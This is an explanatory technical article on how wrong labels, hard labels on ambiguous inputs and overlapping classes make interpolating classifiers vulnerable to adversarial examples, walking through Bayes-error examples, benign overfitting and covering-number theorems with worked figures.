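# Label noise, hard labels and class overlap as causes of distorted decision boundaries and adversarial vulnerability

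## Labels, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained classifier to misclassify an input after a small, deliberately chosen change. In a typical case, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda that a network classifies correctly. People still see a panda, but the network now labels it a wombat. This is a security problem because someone could alter a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. It is also puzzling because the same network may be very accurate on ordinary photographs.

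Researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the training method, the high dimension of the inputs and the training data. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on the role of data and lists wrong labels as one factor, alongside the number of samples and the distance between classes. Two related problems are hard labels on ambiguous inputs, which express no uncertainty, and overlapping classes, where the same input could belong to either class.

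### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a function h that assigns a class to every input x. For an image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, x is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Training fits h to a set of examples, each an input x with a label y. The decision boundary is the set of points where h switches from one class to another. A linear classifier, which assigns classes by the sign of w·x for a fixed vector w, has the flat boundary w·x = 0. The boundary of a deep network is curved and has no simple formula.

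An attacker wants to push x across this boundary with as small a change as possible, and a norm measures the size of that change. The L0 norm counts the numbers that changed, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on its 0–255 scale. Nobody would notice a change of that size in one pixel, but changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.7.

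For a linear classifier with weights w, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂ in L2 and |w·x|/‖w‖₁ in L∞. In d dimensions ‖w‖₁ can be as much as √d times ‖w‖₂, about 55 times for CIFAR-10, so tiny changes to many input coordinates can together move x across the boundary.

Crossing the learned boundary is a mistake only if the true class stays the same. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, therefore call x′ an adversarial example to x when x′ lies within the budget, x and x′ have the same true class, and the classifier h is right at x but wrong at x′. When the learned and true boundaries are both linear, they prove that an adversarial example exists whenever the learned boundary is closer to x (in L2) than the true boundary. One can also exist when the learned boundary is farther away, if the two boundaries meet at a large angle. A distorted boundary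 is thus one that passes near x where the true boundary does not, and the adversarial examples lie between the two.

### Wrong by which standard

The adversarial error of a classifier is the probability that some change within the budget makes it wrong, and robust accuracy is one minus this. The definition looks harmless, but authors disagree about what "wrong" means here. Write c for the true labelling rule. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three tests in the literature for a perturbed input x′:

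- h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the prediction changed;
- h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the prediction differs from the true class of the original input;
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the prediction differs from the true class of the perturbed input.

The definitions all agree if h is right on the original inputs and no change within the budget alters the true class. Otherwise they can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the comparison with c(x′) because only it guarantees a real misclassification. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that perturbed inputs usually come without labels, so one can seldom make this comparison in practice.

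Definitions of adversarial error also differ in whether they compare the prediction with the true rule c or the observed label y. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, compare the prediction at x′ with the true rule at x. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, compare it with y, but in their theorem a fixed rule determines y and only the training labels contain flips, so the two standards are equivalent. The standards differ when classes overlap. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) models the two classes as probability distributions that may overlap, and counts an error whenever the attacker can move x to a point where the prediction differs from x's original label.

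### The Bayes classifier and an example with two Gaussians

When an input x does not determine its class, each class y has a probability p(y|x). The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class for each input. It errs at x with probability 1 − max p(y|x), and the average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error. No classifier can have a lower average error on unperturbed inputs.

Suppose the input is a single number and two classes, A and B, are equally common. Inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for A and +1 for B. The ratio of B's density to A's at x is e^(2x), so p(B|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The Bayes classifier predicts B when x is positive and A when it is negative. A member of B falls below zero with probability 0.159, and a member of A falls above zero with the same probability, so the Bayes error is 15.9%.

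The adversarial error of this best possible classifier under an attack with budget ε = 0.5 depends on which answer counts as correct. If it is the observed label, the attack succeeds on every B below 0.5 and every A above −0.5, and the error is 30.9%. If it is the Bayes rule's answer at the original x, only inputs within 0.5 of the boundary are vulnerable, and the error is 24.2%. If it is the Bayes rule's answer at x′, the error is zero, because the classifier is the Bayes rule. A theorem about one of these quantities may not hold for another.

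Petersen and Zech show that a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples when the data cover every meaningful input, but that it can have them at meaningful inputs that never occur in the data. The Bayes rule determines the classifier's answer only for inputs that occur, which excludes images a camera would not produce, such as a photograph with noise added to it.

### How wrong labels, hard labels and overlap are related

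Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, and the noise rate η is the fraction of wrong labels. A hard label gives all probability to one class, while a soft label spreads it over several, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Class overlap means that more than one class has positive probability in some region of the input space.

When classes overlap, hard labels produce something very similar to label noise. In the two-Gaussian example, p(B|x) is 0.73 at x = 0.5, so a hard label drawn there is A with probability 0.27, even though B is more probable. This happens 1.8% of the time at x = 2 and half the time at x = 0. In general, a hard label drawn from p(y|x) disagrees with the most probable class with probability 1 − max p(y|x). Averaged over all inputs, this is the Bayes error, so about 16% of the labels in this example contradict the Bayes classifier even though each is correct for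 the object it came from. A learner given only x and y cannot distinguish these labels from annotators' mistakes.

Label noise and class overlap have different remedies, though. An annotator can correct a mislabelled picture by looking at it again, but relabelling an ambiguous input only produces another draw from the same p(y|x). A soft label, which the votes of many annotators can approximate, would record the ambiguity but leave the Bayes error unchanged. Reducing overlap requires changing the input, for instance by taking a sharper photograph.

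### Models of label noise

Theorems about label noise depend on an assumption about which labels go wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2021) describes the common assumptions with a transition matrix, whose entry T_ij(x) is the probability that an input x of true class i receives the label j. Under uniform noise with K classes and error rate η, each wrong class has probability η/(K − 1) for every input. Under class-dependent noise, trucks can be mislabelled as automobiles more often than as frogs, but the probabilities are the same for every truck. Under input-dependent noise, a blurred truck can be more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one.

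*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of input-dependent noise for two-class problems. Under Massart noise, the error rate at every input stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Under Tsybakov noise, the rate can approach one half, but only for a small share of inputs. Class overlap in the Gaussian example creates Tsybakov noise, since the rate reaches one half at the boundary but exceeds 0.45 for only about 5% of inputs.

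An attacker may also choose the labels. Diochnos distinguishes malicious noise, where the attacker can relabel only randomly selected examples, from poisoning, where the attacker also chooses the examples.

With two classes and uniform noise at rate η, a classifier with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)R. For any η below one half, this ranks classifiers in the same order as their true error, so the best classifier on clean labels is still the best on noisy ones, given enough data. If uniform noise does harm, it must do so in some way other than changing which classifier is best, such as by causing a model to fit individual wrong labels. Class-dependent noise can move the boundary. If 30% of the B labels in the Gaussian example turn into A, the noisy probability of B is 0.7 times the true one. It then crosses one half at x = 0.46 instead of 0, and more data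 does not correct this shift.

### How many labels are wrong in practice

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model assigned low probability, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example. For two very large datasets, they reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, and the true rate may be higher because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

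Estimates of label error in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, depend heavily on the method. That audit found 5.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel every image from scratch and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects of more than one class and that 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an older one, in which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. He counted 11.1% of the labels as wrong under the newer relabelling and 15.7% under the older. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The overall error rate is probably above 10%, but which labels are wrong is much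 less certain.

| Labels | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), test set | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, test set, against the most common of about 50 human votes | 0.8% | Guo |
| IMDB film reviews, test set | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, test set | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
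| QuickDraw sketches | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation set | 5.8% to 15.7% | Northcutt and colleagues; Volkov and colleagues; Guo |
| CIFAR-10 training images, new labels from one worker each | about 18% | Wei and colleagues |
| The same images, majority of three workers | 9.0% | Wei and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 training images, new labels from one worker each | 40.2% | Wei and colleagues |

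The last three rows come from an experiment and do not describe the labels that ship with CIFAR. Wei and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the training images so they could study ordinary human error, and found that it depends on the input. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the true class alone determines the error rate. For a few classes of CIFAR-100, such as shrew and streetcar, the most common answer was wrong, so collecting more votes would not have helped.

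Much of what audits count as label noise looks more like ambiguity, or like a picture with several objects in it, than a simple mistake. Of the 2,916 wrong ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, the workers agreed on a single better class for 1,428. For the rest, they saw both candidate classes, saw neither, or could not agree. In CIFAR-10, only 18 of the 54 errors had a clear correction.

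Nearly all these figures describe test or validation sets, but a decision boundary depends on the training set, and there is less evidence about errors in training labels. Sanyal and colleagues did find mislabelled training images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the training labels in these two datasets are about as accurate as the test labels, fewer than 1% are wrong. Label noise could then explain much of the adversarial vulnerability of networks trained on them only if so few errors had a very large effect.

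### Fitting the labels and measuring robustness

A wrong label can do that kind of damage only if the model fits it. An interpolating classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Standard training adjusts a deep network in many small steps that each lower a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the label. Networks trained this way come close to fitting every training label, even when the labels are noisy. Their accuracy on ordinary test inputs often still stays high, which researchers call benign overfitting.

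Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each step, it searches for a change δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss on a training input, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered input. In symbols, it minimises the average of max L(h(x + δ), y) over the training examples, where L is the loss and the maximum is over all allowed δ. The altered input keeps the original label y, even if y is wrong.

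Most studies use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find such changes. The attack starts at x or at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then takes a small step in that direction. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the point to the nearest place inside. It repeats this process from the new point, usually ten times or more.

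PGD can fail because its step size is badly chosen or because a defence makes the gradients uninformative, making the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, guards against this by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and one uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. A stronger attack might still succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. These tests normally compare the prediction with the label supplied with the test image, the observed-label standard, so a classifier that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is marked wrong.

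## How fitting a wrong label creates an adversarial region

### Benign overfitting

Statisticians long regarded a model that fits every training label as bad. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes one textbook that rejects a method because it might interpolate the data, and another that expects models with zero training error to "typically generalize poorly". The usual argument is that, for a family of models trained on m examples, the gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new inputs is at most about √(capacity/m), where capacity measures how many different labellings the family can fit. If the family can fit arbitrary wrong labels, its capacity is comparable to m, so the bound is close to one and places no useful limit on the gap.

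Large neural networks can nevertheless fit wrong labels and still classify new inputs well. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. The images were 5,600 cats and dogs with their usual labels and 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Nothing in an automobile image predicts its label, so a network has to fit each of these labels separately. In small or shallow networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the automobiles. Large, deep networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label. The same pattern appeared when the randomly labelled images were themselves cats and dogs.

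The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple example of how this can happen. It gives each input the label of the closest training example, so it always interpolates. A mislabelled example therefore passes its wrong label to every input that is closer to it than to any other example. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about 5% of new inputs get a wrong label, even far from the true boundary. Researchers call this intermediate case tempered overfitting, in which the error stays limited but does not vanish as the training set grows.

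Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, constructed an interpolating rule that does better. It takes a weighted vote among the k nearest training examples, and an example's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. At a training example the rule therefore returns that example's own label, right or wrong, but a short distance away the other neighbors outvote it. Belkin et al. proved that the rule's error approaches the Bayes error as the training set grows, provided that p(y|x) varies smoothly and k grows at a suitable rate.

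Under this rule, the region where a wrong label decides the prediction can be tiny. For two-dimensional inputs, one valid weight is √(R/t), where t is the distance to the example and R is the distance to the first neighbour outside the vote. Suppose that k = 20 and one of the 20 labels is wrong, the expected number at 5% noise. The other 19 have an average weight of 4/3, or about 25 in total, so the wrong label outweighs them only where √(R/t) exceeds 25. That region extends about R/640 from the mislabelled example and covers roughly one part in 400,000 of the neighbourhood's area. The nearest-neighbour rule would give the wrong label to about a twentieth of the neighbourhood.

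A pocket with little volume can still reach a long way. Belkin and colleagues also studied a rule that divides the input space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with training examples at the corners, and interpolates linearly between the corner labels. If one corner has a wrong label, the resulting pocket extends halfway along each edge towards the other corners, whatever the dimension d. It takes up only 1/2^d of the volume, which is a quarter of a triangle but less than a thousandth of the equivalent shape in ten dimensions.

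Overfitting is benign only when the errors around noisy examples are confined to narrow pockets, and some inductive biases prevent this. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, studied functions that fit noisy data exactly while staying about as smooth as possible. Such a function cannot return immediately to the right value after fitting a wrong one, so each noisy example causes errors in a neighbourhood of appreciable size. They proved that, for inputs of fixed dimension and a range of smoothness measures, the error stays a fixed amount above the best possible, however much data the learner has.

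### How a small pocket exposes a large region

Suppose a training image z shows a cat but is labeled "dog", and the classifier fits this label. An attacker can then make the classifier mislabel any other cat image x within ε of z by changing x into z. This works even if the region around z classified as "dog" is tiny, because the attacker chooses the perturbed image. Adversarial error therefore includes every cat image within ε of that region, while ordinary test error includes only those that happen to fall inside it.

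If the pocket is a disc of radius 0.001 and ε is 0.05, the attackable disc has at least 2,500 times the pocket's area. In d dimensions the ratio of volumes is at least 50^d. If the classifier is right at x, the move to z is an error under all three definitions of a wrong prediction, because x and z have the same true class.

Belkin and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, these pockets become dense among the inputs while their total probability shrinks to zero. They assumed that the inputs fill a bounded region, that both classes have positive probability at every point, and that the classifier interpolates and is consistent, meaning its error approaches the Bayes error. Let A_m be the set of inputs where the classifier trained on m examples disagrees with the Bayes classifier. Consistency makes the probability of A_m shrink to zero. But for any ε > 0, once m is large enough, every point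 of the region lies within ε of A_m with probability as close to one as desired.

The proof covers the region with finitely many balls of radius ε/2. Each new training example has a positive chance of landing in a given ball with a label that contradicts the Bayes classifier. With enough examples, every ball almost certainly contains at least one such example. The classifier fits that label, so the example belongs to A_m, and every other input in the ball is at most ε away from it.

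The argument also applies when annotators make no mistakes, because overlapping classes produce labels that contradict the Bayes rule. The theorem is consistent with the observation that neural networks tolerate random changes to an input much better than deliberate ones. A random change seldom lands in a pocket of negligible probability, but an attacker can search for one. However, the theorem proves only that these pockets exist, not that an attack with a limited number of steps will find them. It also does not specify how many training examples are enough.

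Regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) fitted curves to 80 noisy measurements of x³ − x, with x between −2 and 2, then let an attacker shift each new input by up to 0.05. A standard smoothing method had a typical squared error of 0.072 without the attack and 0.158 with it. They then moved the smoothed curve to within 0.3 of each noisy label, changing it only at the 80 training inputs. The error without an attack stayed at 0.072, because new inputs almost never coincide with training inputs, but the error under attack rose from 0.158 to 0.489.

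On a different curve, with shifts of up to 0.1, Peng and Yang increased the number of measurements from 80 to 300. The smoothing method's error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while an interpolating method's error rose from 1.233 to 2.246. Extra measurements help a smoother average out the noise, but they also put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang proved that any closely interpolating method has a worst-case error under attack that stops shrinking once the allowed shift is large enough to put roughly one training example within reach of a typical input.

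They found a similar pattern in a neural network that predicted cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled. Nobody had corrupted these labels, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fitting label noise from that of other forms of overfitting.

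### A guarantee for a finite training set

Sanyal and colleagues answered the question of how many examples are enough, for data with a particular structure. Their Theorem 1 concerns two classes and a true rule c that fixes the class of every input. It assumes that there are N balls of radius ε/2 with these properties:

- a new input falls in at least one of the balls with probability at least a;
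- it falls in any given ball with probability at least b/N, where 0 < b ≤ a;
- all inputs in the same ball have the same true class.

The learner draws m training examples at random, and each label flips independently with probability η. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

m ≥ (N/(bη)) · ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least a under budget ε.

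The proof has five steps.

1. Pick one ball. A training example lands in it with probability at least b/N, and its label flips with probability η. These events are independent, so both happen with probability at least bη/N.
2. The chance that none of the m examples does this is at most (1 − bη/N)^m. Since 1 − u ≤ e^(−u), this is at most e^(−bηm/N).
3. For m as large as the theorem requires, that chance is at most δ/N. Adding it up over the N balls gives at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled training example.
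4. Take a new input x in one of the balls, and let z be a mislabelled example in the same ball. They are at most ε apart, the ball's diameter. The classifier fits the wrong label at z, so its prediction there differs from c(z). The ball contains only one class, so c(z) = c(x), and moving x to z is a successful attack.
5. This applies to every input in every ball, and a new input falls in one of the balls with probability at least a.

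Steps 1 to 3 concern only the data. Step 4 is the first to involve the classifier, and it uses only the classifier's prediction at a mislabelled training example.

Suppose that two equally common, well-separated classes each fill a single ball of diameter ε. Then N = 2 and a = b = 1. With 1% label noise and δ = 5%, an interpolating classifier trained on 738 examples is vulnerable at every input, with 95% certainty. But a perturbation budget of ε is large enough to turn any member of a class into any other member of that class. A smaller ε requires smaller balls, and therefore more of them, and the required sample grows a little faster than N.

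### A worked example with 100 balls

Now suppose that the data fill 100 balls of diameter ε, that each ball is equally likely, and that each contains a single class. A training set of 10,000 examples puts about 100 in each ball. With 5% noise, about five of those have wrong labels. The number varies from ball to ball, and the chance that a given ball has no wrong label at all is

(1 − 0.05/100)^10,000 ≈ e^(−5) ≈ 0.7%.

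On average, then, fewer than one of the 100 balls contains no mislabeled training point, so an interpolating classifier has an expected adversarial error of at least 99.3%. Its ordinary error may still be close to zero if the pockets are small.

With 1% noise, a ball contains one wrong label on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−1), or 37%, so the expected adversarial error is still at least 63%. A few wrong labels can cause this much error because each one makes every input in its ball vulnerable, including about 99 correctly labelled training examples and any new input that lands there. Extra wrong labels in the same ball don't make any more inputs vulnerable.

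With 5% noise and δ = 5%, Theorem 1 requires 2,000 × ln 2,000, or about 15,200, examples here, rather than 10,000. The extra examples are needed to ensure that every ball contains a wrong label. With 10,000 examples, there is roughly an even chance that at least one ball has no wrong label, although such a ball would reduce the adversarial error by only one percentage point.

### Removing the assumptions about balls

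Real data may not come in balls that are equally likely and contain only one class. Paleka and Sanyal proved a version of the theorem that needs neither condition. It replaces the given balls with the covering number of a region S, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together contain S. For a line segment of length 1 and ε = 0.1, each ball is an interval of length 0.1, so the covering number is 10. In the L∞ norm, where balls are squares or cubes, it is 100 for a unit square and 10^d for a unit cube in d dimensions, so inputs with many dimensions require an enormous sample.

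Their Theorem 2 applies to any closed and bounded region S that contains a new input with positive probability P(S). Let N be its covering number. If

m ≥ (8N/(P(S)η)) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least P(S)/4. Corollary 3 is the case where S contains all the data. P(S) is then 1, the theorem needs (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ) examples, and the guaranteed adversarial error is 1/4.

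The proof follows the same plan as before, but removing the two assumptions loses a factor of two in two places.

The first loss deals with balls that contain both classes. One class must account for at least half of the probability in S, and Paleka and Sanyal consider only inputs of that class, both when they look for mislabelled training examples and when they count vulnerable new inputs. They ignore the other class's inputs in these balls.

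The other loss comes from discarding balls that contain so little data that a wrong label might never appear in them. We cover S with N balls and discard each one that contains less than 1/(2N) of the chosen class's probability. We discard at most N balls, so together they contain less than half of that probability, and the remaining balls contain at least half. Multiplying this half by the half left after the first loss gives the quarter in the theorem.

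The last step is to show that each remaining ball receives a wrong label. With high probability, at least mP(S)/4 of the training examples lie in S and belong to the chosen class. Each of these has a probability of at least η/(2N) of both falling in a given remaining ball and having a wrong label. The chance that none of them does both is at most e^(−ηmP(S)/(8N)), which explains the 8 in the formula. For m as large as the theorem requires, this chance is at most δ/(2N), and adding the chances for all the balls completes the argument as before.

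If the 100 balls lie more than ε apart, their covering number is exactly 100, and both theorems apply. At 5% noise and δ = 5%, Corollary 3 requires 16,000 × ln 4,000 examples, or about 132,700. This is almost nine times as many as Theorem 1 of Sanyal and colleagues requires, and the guarantee is only a quarter as strong. The table shows how the quantities change with the noise rate.

| Noise rate η | Wrong labels among 10,000 examples | Chance that a ball has none | Examples needed to guarantee an adversarial error of 100% (single-class balls) | Examples needed to guarantee 25% (any bounded data with covering number 100) |
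|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 61% | 152,000 | 1,327,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 76,000 | 663,500 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.7% | 15,200 | 132,700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.005% | 7,600 | 66,400 |

The benefits of the more general theorem outweigh its drawbacks when the data are uneven. Suppose that one of the 100 balls has a probability of only 0.01%. Sanyal and colleagues' formula now requires about 1.5 million examples at 5% noise if it is applied to all 100 balls, because the rarest ball sets the value of b. One could leave that ball out by hand and lose almost nothing. The discarding step in Paleka and Sanyal's proof does this automatically for any distribution.

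Choosing S differently can also give a weaker guarantee from a smaller sample. If 20% of inputs lie in a cube of side ε, a single L∞ ball covers them, so N = 1. At 5% noise and δ = 5%, about 3,000 examples then guarantee an adversarial error of at least 5%, however widely the other 80% of inputs are spread.

### Which classifiers the theorems cover

Both theorems hold for every interpolating classifier, whatever its architecture, training method or behaviour between training examples, because their proofs use only its predictions at the mislabelled examples. Once every ball contains a mislabelled example, every classifier that fits the training set is vulnerable, and choosing a different one cannot bring the adversarial error below the guaranteed level.

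Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples, where it returns the wrong label. If inputs have a continuous distribution, a new input almost never coincides with a training example, so the ordinary error is zero. In the 100-ball example, the adversarial error would still be 100% once every ball contained a wrong label. No real training method produces such a classifier, but it shows that perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs gives no protection against adversarial ones.

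The argument does not apply to a classifier that does not fit the noise. In the worked example, the true rule's predictions differ from about 5% of the labels, so it does not interpolate and neither theorem covers it. If balls of different classes lie more than 2ε apart and the true rule gives every point the class of the nearest ball, its adversarial error on these data is zero.

A learner can sometimes find such a rule from noisy labels. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for inputs on a number line that cluster within 1/4 of certain whole numbers, where the class of a cluster depends on the binary digits of its number. One family of models rounds each input to the nearest whole number before classifying it. Such a model assigns one class to the whole cluster, so it cannot fit both the right and the wrong labels there. With enough data, most labels in each cluster are right, and the model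 with the fewest training errors is the true rule. It has zero ordinary error and zero adversarial error for any budget below 1/4.

Another model family in the example classifies an input by whether it falls in any of a list of intervals. It can fit every label with zero ordinary error by putting each mislabelled example in its own interval. Any member of this family that fits every label has an adversarial error of at least 10%, once the sample is large enough for the perturbation budget. The data and the noise are the same for both families, so whether the wrong labels do harm depends only on the choice of model family.

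If a classifier fits only a random half of the wrong labels, the proof of Theorem 1 still holds with η/2 in place of η. In the 100-ball example with 10,000 examples and 5% noise, the chance that a ball contains no fitted wrong label rises from 0.7% to about 8%. This calculation assumes that the fitted wrong labels are spread evenly, which may not be true of a real network.

Peng and Yang found a corresponding threshold in regression. Interpolation does not worsen the best achievable error rate if the curve is allowed to miss each label by a sufficiently large multiple of √(ln m). The largest of m normally distributed errors is about that size, so this tolerance lets the curve leave nearly all the noise unfitted.

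Results for linear models appear to conflict. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more parameters than examples and proved that when overfitting is benign, the interpolating solution with the smallest weights is always vulnerable, even if the true function is robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial error if the perturbations are moderate.

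Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with the covering theorems, because the theorems require enough examples that mislabelled ones lie within ε of a large share of inputs. A linear classifier can fit arbitrary labels only when the inputs have at least roughly as many dimensions as there are examples. Random points in that many dimensions usually lie far apart, so a moderate perturbation of a new input seldom reaches a mislabelled training example.

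## Why real networks suffer more than the theorems require

The covering theorems explain how a few wrong labels can expose most inputs, but they require far more data than anyone has. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.2 in L∞, each covering ball is a cube of side 0.2, so 5 cubes span the range of one pixel and 5^784, or about 10^548, fill the space of all possible images. (Paleka and Sanyal print 10^784, apparently a slip that does not affect their argument.) The required sample is larger still. Yet wrong labels sharply raised the adversarial error of a convolutional network that Sanyal and colleagues trained on only about 50,000 MNIST images.

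Real digits fill a tiny part of that cube, so their covering number must be much smaller. If images vary in only k independent ways, the covering number grows like (1/ε)^k and the required sample like (1/ε)^k/η. For a training set of fixed size, a given adversarial error should appear once η·ε^k reaches a certain value. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against results for a deep network on CIFAR-10. The adversarial error was about 80% both with 70% label noise and a budget of 0.001 and with 10% noise and a budget of 0.004. Quadrupling the budget offset a sevenfold drop in noise, so 4^k = 7 and k is about 1.4. CIFAR-10 images surely vary in more than two independent ways, and if k were 10, quadrupling the budget should offset a millionfold drop in noise.

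### Why a better proof would not help

No theorem that covers every interpolating classifier and every distribution can close this gap. Proposition 4 of Paleka and Sanyal gives a counterexample. Inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and an input belongs to class 1 if its first coordinate exceeds 1/2. The attacker can move an input by an L2 distance of less than 1/4. The training set contains 1.01^d examples, which is about 19 trillion when d = 3,072, and the noise rate can take any value below 1. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples, so it fits all the noise, but its adversarial error tends to zero as d grows.

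An attack on a new input x can succeed in two ways:

- **A mislabelled example lies within ε of x.** Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always nearly perpendicular, about 1.41 apart. The chance that x falls within 1/4 of a given training example is at most e^(−d/40). Since there are at most e^(d/80) examples, the chance that x is near any of them is at most e^(−d/80).
- **The true boundary lies within ε of x.** The first coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√d, so it seldom comes close to 1/2.

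The example is artificial, because almost every input belongs to class 0. With the threshold at zero instead of 1/2, nearly every input would lie within 1/4 of the true boundary, and even the true rule would be vulnerable. But the example still shows that fitting noise does not always cause harm, even with exponentially many training examples. A theorem that predicts harm from 50,000 images therefore needs a further assumption about the data or the model. Paleka and Sanyal argue that the missing factor is inductive bias.

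### How inductive bias enlarges the damage

Their Theorem 7 compares two model families on the same data. The inputs lie on a horizontal line segment in the plane, and the true class changes at its midpoint. An attacker can also move an input up or down, off the segment, where there are no data.

A model in the first family follows the true rule except at the mislabelled examples, so each wrong label makes only the inputs within ε of that example vulnerable. In the second family, a wrong label of 1 creates a T-shaped region. The stem touches the segment only at the mislabelled example, but the head extends γ to each side just above the segment. Any input below the head is vulnerable because a small upward move carries it into the wrong region.

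Suppose the segment is 100 units long, ε is 0.1, and 10 labels are wrong, 5 of them on inputs of class 0. In the first family, the 10 wrong labels expose at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 units, or 2% of the inputs. In the second family with γ = 2, the 5 wrong labels on class 0 expose 5 × 4 = 20 units, or 20%, if the heads do not overlap. Most of these inputs are much farther than ε from any mislabelled example. The harm depends on the width of the head, so it no longer requires a wrong label in every small ball.

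Paleka and Sanyal offer this as an illustration rather than a model of real networks, but they found something similar in a small experiment. They drew 50 points in three dimensions, with a class that depended only on the first coordinate and very little variation in the third. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons until it fitted them all. In the plane where the data were concentrated, the mislabelled points exposed only small discs around themselves. But 0.04 above or below that plane, the network assigned almost every point to a single class. An attacker could therefore change the prediction for nearly any input by moving it 0.04 along the third coordinate. The pattern appeared in all three runs, but with so few points and dimensions it is only suggestive.

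Robustness also depended on the model family in the number-line example of Sanyal and colleagues, where rounding models resisted the noise and lists of intervals did not. Both kinds of model are easy to learn (their Theorem 3). To learn a rounding model, the learner takes a majority vote in each cluster and then solves linear equations to find which binary digits matter. Unlike the rounding family, the interval family is translation-invariant, meaning that shifting every interval by the same amount gives another member of the family. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the invariances built into neural networks, which help with ordinary accuracy, may therefore make the networks less robust.

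### Linear models and very wide networks

Linear regression shows how fitting noise can make an input vulnerable to attack even when it is far from any mislabelled example. Suppose that, besides its useful features, each input has d = 100,000 coordinates that carry no information. Each coordinate has variance 1/d, so together they form a vector of length about 1. The training set has m = 1,000 examples, whose numerical labels contain random errors of variance σ². Ridgeless regression chooses the smallest weights that fit these labels exactly.

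Because the faint parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular, the learner can fit the error in one label by adding a multiple of that example's faint part to the weights, almost without changing its predictions on the other examples. A new input's faint part is also nearly perpendicular to all of these additions, so they have little effect on its prediction. The mean squared change is about mσ²/d, or 0.01σ².

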